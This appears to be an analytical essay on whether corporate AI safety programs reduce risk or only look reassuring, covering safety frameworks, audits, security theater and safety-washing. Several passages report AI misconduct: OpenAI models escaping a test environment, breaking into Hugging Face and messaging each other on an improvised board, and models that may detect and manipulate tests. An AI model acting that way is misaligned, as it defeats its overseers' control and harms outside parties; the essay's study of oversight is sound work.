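# Visible Safety Measures and Actual Risk Reduction in Corporate AI Safety Programs

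## What corporate AI safety programs contain and why their effect is hard to measure

A corporate AI safety program consists of the rules, people, tests and software a company uses to try to keep its AI systems from doing harm. The harm can range from small and fairly common, such as a customer-service chatbot giving out a stranger's address, to rare and enormous, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

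A company can easily name the members of its safety committee or display a certificate, but it has far more trouble showing that its AI safety program has made an accident less likely. Critics accuse some companies of safety-washing, which means overstating how much their work improves safety. The accusation is hard to prove or rebut because nobody directly observes how much a program reduces risk.

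A safety artifact is anything a company can point to as evidence of safety effort, such as a committee, policy, exercise, certificate, report or purchased product. A control is any technical or organizational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an incident. Many things are both. For example, a committee listed on a company's website is an artifact, and it also acts as a control when it uses its power to stop a product launch.

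### At a frontier developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, build their programs around a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which tests and safeguards dangerous capabilities require. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, nine name capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

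One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models past that threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls on which trusted users are exempt from them, rewards for outsiders who find a way around the safeguards, and various security measures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. Under this framework, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records the first use of the "Critical" level, in September 2026. With the right tools, the Astra model can find unknown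 security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Someone has to decide what to do when a model crosses a risk threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter chairs it, and it had four members when Fortune (2025) reported that it could halt releases. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also advises the US government's AI testing center.

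Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders bounties for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and has also built an automated system to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* compares this system with the bounties the company ran on its biological-weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11, 2026. The goal was for the system to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of bounty hunters, and in October Anthropic declared the goal met.

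When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and their results. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company warned in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that it was getting harder to rule out that the models had reached one threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic now also writes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its deployed models together. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) is structured as an argument, with numbered claims (for instance, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities) and a list of limitations (for instance, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes).

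Outside testers check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organizations that have begun to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Earlier that month, METR had reviewed one section of Anthropic's August report, with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

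Besides the documents, safety programs include safeguards that outsiders seldom see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protections against misuse once the public does.

### At a deployer

Most companies do not train frontier models. A deployer uses a system that someone else built and usually has little say over the model's training, so its safety program covers what staff may do with the system, which data the system may access and which actions it may take.

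Corporate AI safety programs usually start with an AI policy, a set of rules for staff. The Associated Press published one in August 2023 that requires its journalists to treat the output of generative AI tools as unvetted source material. Larger companies may add an ethics committee to review proposed uses, as IBM does with its AI Ethics Board. Some hold tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through their response to an imagined incident, such as a chatbot leaking customer records. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran one about AI in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry.

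Deployers can also buy a governance platform, such as IBM's watsonx.governance, to inventory, document or monitor their AI systems. They can hire an auditor to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The auditor checks that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no maximum rate of errors or accidents. Amazon Web Services, which supplies AI to many deployers, announced in November 2024 that it had been certified.

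### Legibility and risk reduction

Legibility is how easily an outsider such as a regulator, a board, a customer or the public can see and understand a measure. It varies by audience. Anthropic commits to sharing the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with all regular-clearance staff, while the public version omits material such as trade secrets and details that could help someone cause harm. Legislators can also require legibility. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice.

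Risk reduction is the fall in the probability or severity of harm compared with what would have happened without the measure. For one year, it is a sum over all the incidents that could happen:

risk reduction = Σ (probability without the control − probability with it) × harm

The list of incidents accounts for severity because a break-in that the company stops within half an hour and one that lasts a week are listed separately, each with its own harm. A good alarm shifts probability from the long break-in to the short one.

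In a hypothetical example, a retailer's chatbot could leak customer records, at a cost of $5 million, or, much more rarely, let an attacker into the payment system, at a cost of $200 million. The retailer installs a guardrail, which is software that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. The guardrail cuts the yearly probability of a leak from 2% to 1% but leaves the probability of a payment break-in at 0.1%. This reduces expected losses by (0.02 − 0.01) × $5 million, or $50,000 a year, from $300,000 ($100,000 from leaks and $200,000 from break-ins) to $250,000. Halving the probability of the more frequent incident therefore reduces the retailer's expected losses by only a sixth.

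The retailer could not do this calculation from its own records. Once it has the guardrail, it cannot observe the probability of a leak in the same year without it. It does not really observe the probability with the guardrail either, because it sees only whether a leak happened. Of 100 such retailers, about 98 would get through the year without a leak if they had no guardrail, and about 99 would if they had one. One year without a leak is therefore almost no evidence that the guardrail works. Ten such years in a row have a probability of 90% with the guardrail and 82% without it, so even they are weak evidence.

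The resources a safety measure uses are much easier to measure than its effect. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which samples every token (the fragments of text that a model processes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring requires roughly 20% extra computing, but nobody can give a comparable figure for the break-ins it will prevent.

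### How many companies a study would need

The natural remedy is to compare many companies, some with the control and some without. Suppose that serious incidents strike 2% of companies a year and that a control halves this to 1%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none (a 5% two-sided test). They also want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real (80% power). The standard approximation for the size of each group is then:

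n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference the researchers hope to find. They need about 2,300 company-years in each group, or 4,600 in all. The finding would then rest on about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other.

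A control that halves serious incidents would be very good. If it cut them by only a quarter, to 1.5%, each group would need about 10,800 company-years. If incidents were ten times rarer and the control still halved them, each group would need about 23,500. Such studies are impractical for frontier developers. Only twelve had published frameworks by the end of 2025, so with six in each group, even the original study would take more than 380 years. There are enough deployers, but the calculation assumes that the control is assigned at random and that the researchers learn of every incident.

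A company can show the public a safety committee on the day it forms. OpenAI (2024), for example, announced its Safety and Security Committee the day its board created it.

### Adaptive attackers, changing systems and private incidents

The calculation also holds the 2% and the 1% fixed, but in practice they change. People who want to misuse a model study its safeguards, so a control that halves incidents at first may do much less a few months later. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard against weapons misuse but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". The company also warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, which would make a good test result much weaker evidence of safety.

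AI systems also change, often within months and sometimes without new training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes gains that arise after a developer has finished a model, such as when users give it more computing time or connect it to tools. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A test before release can miss abilities that appear only in such combinations. Safeguards change too, and Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. A five-year study would therefore average over systems and safeguards that had little in common.

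The record of incidents is also incomplete, because companies keep many incidents private and fail to notice some. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, has assembled a timeline of the Hugging Face breach from public disclosures. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Better monitoring can make a company look worse, because the company will record incidents that one with weaker monitoring would miss.

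Industries with rare disasters can also use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats such cases as an aspiration and says that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Procedure is easier to check, and Anthropic's policy states that the outside review the company plans to commission about once a year will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

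### Visible or not, effective or not

A safety measure can be visible, reduce risk, do both or do neither. For example, a bank might require a person to approve any payment over $1,000 before its AI agent can send it. Customers see the pause and the software enforces it, so the control is visible and, provided the approver reads the request, effective. An ethics committee that a company announces but convenes only after its products have shipped is visible but does nothing to reduce the risk from those products.

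Protection of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, can be effective and nearly invisible. In 2024, Anthropic outlined plans to require more than one person to authorize access to the weights and to plant fake weights as bait for thieves. These measures could lower the risk of theft, but an outsider can hardly confirm that they exist, and publishing the details would help an attacker. A measure can also be neither visible nor effective, as OpenAI's monitoring was when it was not running on the model that escaped. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

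A visible measure may well be effective. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in court that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions had held up others. It is unknown whether any of those delays prevented harm, but a committee that can delay a release has a way to prevent harm. Visibility can also contribute to a measure's effect. METR could question whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold because Anthropic had written the threshold down and let an outsider look at the evidence.

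## Security theater and the cost of false reassurance

An ethics committee that meets only after products have shipped may still lead customers who hear of it to trust the products more, and regulators to turn their attention to companies that have no committee. In his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the name "security theater" to measures like this, which make people feel safer without making them safer.

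### Feeling secure and being secure

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) treats security as both a reality and a feeling. The reality depends on how likely various harms are and how much each countermeasure reduces them. The feeling depends on how people react to the risks and the countermeasures, so people can feel more or less safe than they are.

Schneier's best-known target is the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens passengers at US airports. He objects to its 3.4-ounce limit on containers of liquid because attackers can combine several small bottles after the checkpoint and can try to get past the scanners as many times as they like. When the TSA began to allow 12-ounce bottles of hand sanitizer in March 2020, Schneier took this as an admission that the limit had never mattered. In 2018 he wrote that only reinforced cockpit doors and passengers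 who know they need to fight back had made flying safer since the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) counts investigation, intelligence and emergency response, which travelers see little of, among the best defenses against terrorism.

The rule that passengers take off their shoes lasted from 2006 until July 2025. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, attributed the change to new technology and added layers of screening, as Michigan Public reported in *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). Schneier put the number of terrorists the TSA had caught or deterred at "probably zero" in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The shoes finally come off TSA’s ‘security theater’* (2025). Neither offered a measurement, and the end of the rule is consistent with both Schneier's view that it never did much and Noem's view that better equipment replaced it.

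By 2007 Schneier had also come to defend some security theater. His example is a radio tag that hospitals fasten to a newborn's ankle, which sets off an alarm if someone carries the baby out of the maternity ward. There had been about 233 infant abductions in the United States in 22 years, with roughly 4 million births a year, so a baby's chance of being abducted was about 1 in 375,000, compared with a 1 in 145 chance of dying in infancy.

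On these figures, even a perfect alarm in every hospital would prevent only about 11 abductions a year. At a hypothetical $10 per birth, the tags would cost $40 million a year, or almost $4 million per abduction prevented. The cost per abduction prevented would be higher still, because hospital education programs had already reduced the number of abductions. Schneier thinks the tags are worthwhile, even though the standard he applies to airports would have hospitals spend the money on the things that actually kill infants. His reason is that doctors often take babies away for tests, mothers fear abduction far more than the odds justify, and a cheap bracelet brings their fear closer to the actual risk.

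Both judgments can be right, since one is about abductions and the other is about distress. But the defense only works if nobody drops a useful precaution because of the tag. Calming a mother doesn't change how safe her baby is, but a nurse who stops watching the door because it has an alarm makes the ward more dangerous. Schneier accepts a version of this limit, saying that theater helps when people feel less safe than they are and does harm once they feel safer than they are. He adds that politicians and corporations usually use it to avoid the hard work of real security.

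Reassurance can also outlast the facts that justified it. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, Glaskowsky (2008) reports that an audience member at one of Schneier's talks raised this objection. If the danger later grows, people will still feel reassured and will underestimate it. This matters for AI because a model's abilities can change within months.

Nobody has a figure like 1 in 375,000 for an AI catastrophe, so nobody can tell whether a company that calms the public is correcting an exaggerated fear or creating a false sense of safety. The company may have good reasons to calm the public in either case. In *Rational Astrologies and Security* (2025), Schneier and John Kelsey describe organizations that face a problem with no good solution but must still persuade regulators, customers or a jury that they did all they could. A measure can serve that purpose well even when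 there is little evidence that it works.

### What happened when auditors tested the checkpoints

In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through TSA checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials briefed on the results (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, ABC News, 2015). The department classified the official figures, but government officials confirmed the count to CNN (*TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*, Las Vegas Review-Journal).

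The DHS Office of Inspector General, which ran the tests, published a one-page summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration’s Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). The tests covered the body scanners, the software that marks suspicious spots on an outline of the passenger's body, and the screeners who resolve each alarm. In *TSA: Security Gaps*, Inspector General John Roth (2015) told Congress that his auditors had no special knowledge or training and had tested the whole checkpoint under real conditions at eight airports of different sizes. ABC News had described "Red Teams" at dozens of airports. Roth is the better source on the method, and his account reflects worse on the TSA because it means that people without specialist skills got past the checkpoint.

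Three detections in 70 attempts is a rate of 4%. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, which is poor even at the upper end. Seventy attempts were enough to show this because the auditors staged the attacks themselves instead of waiting for real ones. A study that waits for real incidents may need thousands of company-years of data. Red-teaming applies the same method to AI, although researchers reviewing the practice have asked whether it is also security theater.

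The tests measured detection, but a checkpoint can also deter. Schneier himself thinks basic screening stops amateurs. The TSA found 5,028 firearms at checkpoints in the first nine months of 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, though this count doesn't show how many it missed or whether any of the owners meant harm. Roth did not want to scrap the checkpoint either. He pointed out that intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers, so somebody has to screen every passenger.

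Roth traced the failures to technology, procedures and human error, all of which an agency can work on. Two years later, screeners found about 30% of the mock weapons and explosives, which was still a bad result but several times better than the earlier 4%. Passengers could hardly have noticed the difference. Spending did not predict improvement either. When Roth's office retested checked-baggage screening in 2014, it found no progress since 2009, despite an investment of more than $550 million.

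### Cockpit doors and air marshals

A test of detection leaves open whether a measure is worth its price. Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, tried to answer that for two defenses against a repeat of September 11: hardened cockpit doors and armed air marshals. They used this formula:

cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (share of risk removed × yearly deaths without the new security measures)

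Stewart and Mueller assume that, without the security measures introduced after 2001, an attack on the scale of September 11 would happen once a decade, killing an average of 300 people a year. They also assume that everything done before boarding, from intelligence to baggage checks, removes half of this risk. They divide the other half equally among cockpit doors, air marshals, and resistance by crew and passengers, which gives each 16.67%. But marshals can only help on flights they are on. Estimates at the time put them on around 5% of flights, and Stewart and Mueller use 10%, in case marshals are assigned to the more dangerous flights based on intelligence. This cuts the marshals' share to 1.67%.

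| | Hardened cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

US regulators typically accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, a standard that cockpit doors easily meet and air marshals miss by a wide margin. Saving a life with marshals costs 225 times as much as saving one with doors. This is because marshals cost 22.5 times as much overall, and they are absent from nine flights in ten, which accounts for the remaining factor of 10.

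The equal shares are a guess, so Stewart and Mueller test how much the results depend on them. The doors would still meet the $10 million limit if they removed only 1.33% of the risk. The marshals would miss it even if nothing else worked and they stopped every hijacking on the flights they were on, because each life saved would still cost $30 million. The assumed frequency of attacks doesn't change how the two measures compare, but it affects whether either is worth buying. Under the original shares, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, close to the limit, if an attack like September 11 happened once a century. The marshals would meet the limit only if one happened about every seven months.

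The calculation leaves out economic damage, and including it would make both measures look better. It also gives the marshals no separate credit for deterring hijackers. Schneier once said he was "on the fence about sky marshals", according to Reason's *Security Theater*. Stewart and Mueller were more pessimistic in a later book. They estimated that the marshals cost more than $1 billion a year and reduce the risk by only 0.2%, according to the Mershon Center, where Mueller worked.

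These examples show that the size of a program is a poor guide to its effect. A government can point to 2,500 or more armed marshals, but passengers' willingness to fight back costs nothing and appears in no agency's budget. The examples do not show that visible measures are worse than hidden ones, since most passengers notice neither the lock on the cockpit door nor the marshal in first class.

### Can solving a safety problem increase the danger?

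Security theater is dangerous when it only reassures people, but a control that works can also give false reassurance. For example, a guardrail on a retailer's chatbot might halve the probability of a data leak, saving $50,000 a year in expected losses. If the guardrail makes the retailer feel safe enough to give the chatbot wider access to its payment system, the yearly probability of a $200 million break-in might double from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected loss from break-ins would then rise by $200,000 a year, four times what the guardrail saves.

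In November 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai, known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, applied similar reasoning to the whole field of AI safety. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. (The word describes problems here, rather than safety measures.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

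1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. Other problems are too obscure for them to grasp, and they may well deploy while those remain unsolved.
3. Solving an understandable problem therefore removes an obstacle and brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the obscure problems, some of which could be catastrophic.
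5. So, for someone who mainly wants to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly understandable problems has little value and may do harm.

Suppose researchers will need five years to solve the problems that leaders understand and eight to solve an obscure but deadly one. Leaders deploy in year five, and the deadly problem remains unsolved for three years after deployment. If extra effort solves the problems leaders understand by year three, they deploy then, and the deadly one remains unsolved for five years. If somebody instead gets leaders to understand the obscure problem, they wait until year eight to deploy.

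Wei Dai's remedy is to make an obscure problem understandable, which is "almost as good as solving it" because leaders will then hold back until someone solves it. Wei Dai considers this more urgent than working directly on either obscure or well-understood problems, since even a good solution may go unused if the people in charge do not see why they need it.

Wei Dai's examples of understandable problems are a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on demand and one that openly wishes for human extinction. The original post gave no examples of obscure problems because, Wei Dai explained, readers would tend to misunderstand or dismiss them. Wei Dai later published a list. One candidate for an obscure problem, which came up in a June 2026 interview with Forethought, is whether people need to understand how philosophical reasoning works before they can trust AI systems to answer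 crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Objections to Wei Dai's argument

Many who replied to the post disputed the first premise. One called it the "halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders to deploy a system even if somebody demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophe.

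If they are right, the example has a different outcome. If competition forces deployment in year four regardless of what remains unsolved, solving the understandable problems by year three loses no time and spares the world a year of living with those flaws.

Wei Dai replied that the argument can be restricted to problems that actually delay deployment. The logic then holds, but the conclusion is narrower, because someone has to find out which problems those are. Some probably exist, given the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee reportedly requested. The Grok case is weaker evidence than it looks, since it concerned offensive speech and a customer's decision to buy. Still, the objection also weakens the remedy, because leaders who deploy despite the problems they understand today would presumably deploy despite one that Wei Dai had just explained to them.

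Other critics defended work on understandable problems for its own sake. One argued that a poor model specification, the document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave, would not delay a release at Anthropic, so improving it lowers the risk without changing the release date. The critic also thought the best time to work on a danger is often when it has become easy to understand, because researchers can then demonstrate it and test solutions. Wei Dai also acknowledges Paul Christiano's counterargument that making today's models behave may build the knowledge needed for harder problems. Wei Dai responds by asking whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

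A skeptic might also doubt that the obscure problems matter much. If specialists have spent years explaining why a problem is dangerous and convinced hardly anyone, it may not be very dangerous. One commenter worried that the post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". Wei Dai was reluctant to give examples, which made this objection hard to rebut, although a problem can be both obscure and real.

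I would not want to settle the dispute in general, and the answer probably differs by problem.

The argument is most convincing for a problem that is the last thing holding up a release, and least convincing for routine improvements that no executive is waiting for. It also gives some reason to be suspicious of published safety frameworks, because a company that has dealt with every danger its framework names may feel free to proceed even if the framework leaves out others. Wei Dai agreed with one commenter that the most important obscure problem may be that decision-makers do not realize this.

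### Safety-washing, motive and effect

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing," which originally described hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment while saving on laundry. An AI company might do something similar by creating a safety team with little power, choosing whichever definition of safety suits its products, or publicizing a minor safeguard as though it dealt with the main danger. If this wins over customers and regulators, the company has less reason to pay for safeguards that work.

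Some critics say AI executives warn of human extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to obtain regulations that only large companies can satisfy. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that some of these executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence, which was written up, in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast interview, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

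Alexander also points to people with no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control.

This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, at least in Amodei's case, because he expressed it years before he had anything to sell. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Alexander himself cites Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser who in 2017 proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they could raise more money and win.

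A company whose leaders sincerely fear AI can still be accused of safety-washing, because the accusation concerns what its safety work achieves. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". He and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, both believe that AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether Anthropic is handling that risk acceptably.

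In aviation, too, the motive behind a security measure does not determine whether it works. Airlines hardened their cockpit doors because the government ordered them to, but the doors resist hijackers as well as they would if the airlines had wanted them. The screeners who missed 67 of 70 mock weapons and explosives may have been doing their best. Similarly, a company that buys a guardrail only to impress its customers may still prevent some leaks, and a devoted safety team may build a safeguard that fails.

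A company's motives for adopting a safety measure matter more when outsiders cannot inspect the result. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to get past its guardrails, so users need not care why the company installed them. But users cannot check how well the company guards its model weights, so they have to rely partly on their judgment of the people in charge.

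## Sociological explanations of visible compliance

Outsiders who cannot inspect a safeguard have to judge a company by what they can see, such as its policies and committees. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how this affects organizations, mostly in schools, hospitals, personnel departments and hazardous industries, and few of their explanations depend on anyone being dishonest.

The explanations are easier to compare using a hypothetical lender that buys an AI model to screen loan applications. A new law then requires companies to take "reasonable care" that their AI systems do not treat people unfairly, but does not define the term. Within three months, the lender has a seven-member AI ethics committee with a charter and a page on the company's website.

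### Copying what respectable organizations have

The usual explanation for departments, programs and written procedures was that they help people coordinate complicated work. But researchers who observed organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered another reason why such structures spread. Their mechanism runs roughly as follows:

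1. Laws, professions and public opinion establish that a proper organization has certain parts, such as a personnel department or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted, whether or not anyone has shown that the parts work.
2. An organization that adopts the parts gains legitimacy. Investors, customers and officials trust it more, and critics find it harder to call it negligent.
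3. The standard parts often fit the actual work badly, because general rules meet unusual cases and rules from different sources conflict.
4. Enforcing the rules strictly would disrupt the work, and abandoning them would cost legitimacy. The organization therefore keeps the rules on paper and lets staff do the job as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.
5. A close inspection would expose the gap, so managers and outsiders tend to avoid one and assume that everybody is acting in good faith.

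A "No Smoking" sign helps protect an organization from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Economic forecasts can similarly protect managers whose plans have failed, by letting them show that they followed a prudent procedure.

On this account, the lender forms its committee because other lenders have one and investors have started to ask about it. The committee meets monthly, but the engineers adjust the model every week. Waiting for approval would delay their work, so they start sending the committee a quarterly summary instead. The charter still promises a review of every change, although nobody intended to deceive anyone.

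Meyer and Rowan expect visible compliance mostly where outsiders have trouble judging what an organization produces. They point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but would find it harder to show that a high school graduate was poorly educated. AI safety resembles both cases, since outsiders can test a chatbot's guardrail but cannot see whether a safety measure prevented a catastrophe.

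### How a company's idea of compliance becomes the law's

Meyer and Rowan treat the law mainly as a source of pressure on organizations. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that organizations also influence the law. She started with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination but did not clearly define it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarizing her 1992 article, explains that employers were left to work out what discrimination meant and how to measure their own compliance.

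Employers responded with measures they could show, such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another until they became the normal way to comply. When employees sued, employers pointed to the structures, and judges came to treat them as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. That gave other employers a reason to adopt them. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that organizations help determine the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

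*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power and when the case's legal theory required them to rule on something about the organization they could not observe.

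Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analyzed a representative sample of opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the structures uncritically, though that reliance may not have caused the wins.

These results are correlations, and they come only from disputes that reached a judge's written ruling. They may also partly reflect that employers with good grievance procedures discriminate less and so ought to win more often. Even then, a judge who doesn't ask whether a procedure works cannot tell a good one from a bad one, so this explanation does not justify the judge's reasoning.

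In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court partly brought the structures into the law by giving employers a defense against some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. A written policy with a complaints procedure became the obvious way to show reasonable care.

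The lender's committee could follow the same path. Suppose a rejected applicant sues. The judge cannot easily tell whether the model is fair but can read the committee's charter and minutes. If the judge accepts these as proof of reasonable care, lawyers will advise every lender to form a committee, and in ten years "reasonable care" may mean having one. If the committee has not changed how the lender treats applicants, it is an example of symbolic compliance, which means adopting structures that signal obedience to a law without changing the conduct the law regulates.

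*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the common assumption in this literature that policymakers sincerely want the practices they promote. Legislators who need to look active on AI could be content with a law that only leads companies to set up committees.

### Checking the system instead of the result

An auditor may examine the lender's committee every year, whereas a judge sees it only if somebody sues. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power tried to explain why auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management despite so little evidence of what it achieved.

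According to Power, an auditor cannot watch every operation, and often nobody agrees on how to measure the quality of the work. The auditor therefore checks whether the organization has a system for checking itself, which Power calls the "control of control". To pass, the organization has to keep records that an auditor can follow, so it reorganizes some of its work around producing them. The auditor then certifies the system, but the public takes the certificate as a judgment of the results. If a certified organization fails badly, people tend to blame that particular audit and demand stricter ones, and less often ask whether an audit could have caught the problem.

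An auditor at the lender might confirm that the committee met 12 times, that enough members attended and that every model has a signed review form, even if the committee has never improved a decision about a loan.

Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. In one, the organization sets up a unit to deal with the auditors, and everyone else carries on as before. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, quote Power's remark that new audit committees and audit officers can be a sign of this. In the other, which Power calls colonization, the auditors' values take over the work. Suppose one of the lender's reviewers used to phone rejected applicants to ask whether the stated reason made sense. A phone call leaves little for an auditor to examine, so the reviewer stops calling and fills in forms instead. Colonization does more damage here because it removes a useful check.

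Auditing a system can still reveal a serious weakness before it hurts anyone, such as nobody at the lender having the authority to switch off a faulty model. When accidents are rare, an auditor who relied on results instead might wait decades for them. Power's argument is about how much a certificate can prove, and it doesn't establish how often the audited systems work.

### Plans for disasters nobody knows how to manage

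In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined what he called "fantasy documents", which are plans for disasters that have hardly any precedent. An auditor can check a system for handling ordinary errors against past errors, but has little experience to check these plans against.

Such a plan typically begins when an organization wants to do something dangerous, such as run a nuclear power plant or ship oil through icy waters. Regulators and the public want to know what will happen if the worst occurs. The planners cannot answer from experience, so they argue that the new hazard is similar to one they understand. They then write down who will do what, with which equipment and how quickly. The detail makes the danger look manageable, and if the audience accepts the plan, the organization can go ahead.

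One of Clarke's cases is American planning for nuclear war. Officials proposed to evacuate cities before an attack, drawing on experience with hurricanes and other natural disasters. But unlike a hurricane, a nuclear attack could be aimed at the places people had fled to, and it could leave most of them unable to go home.

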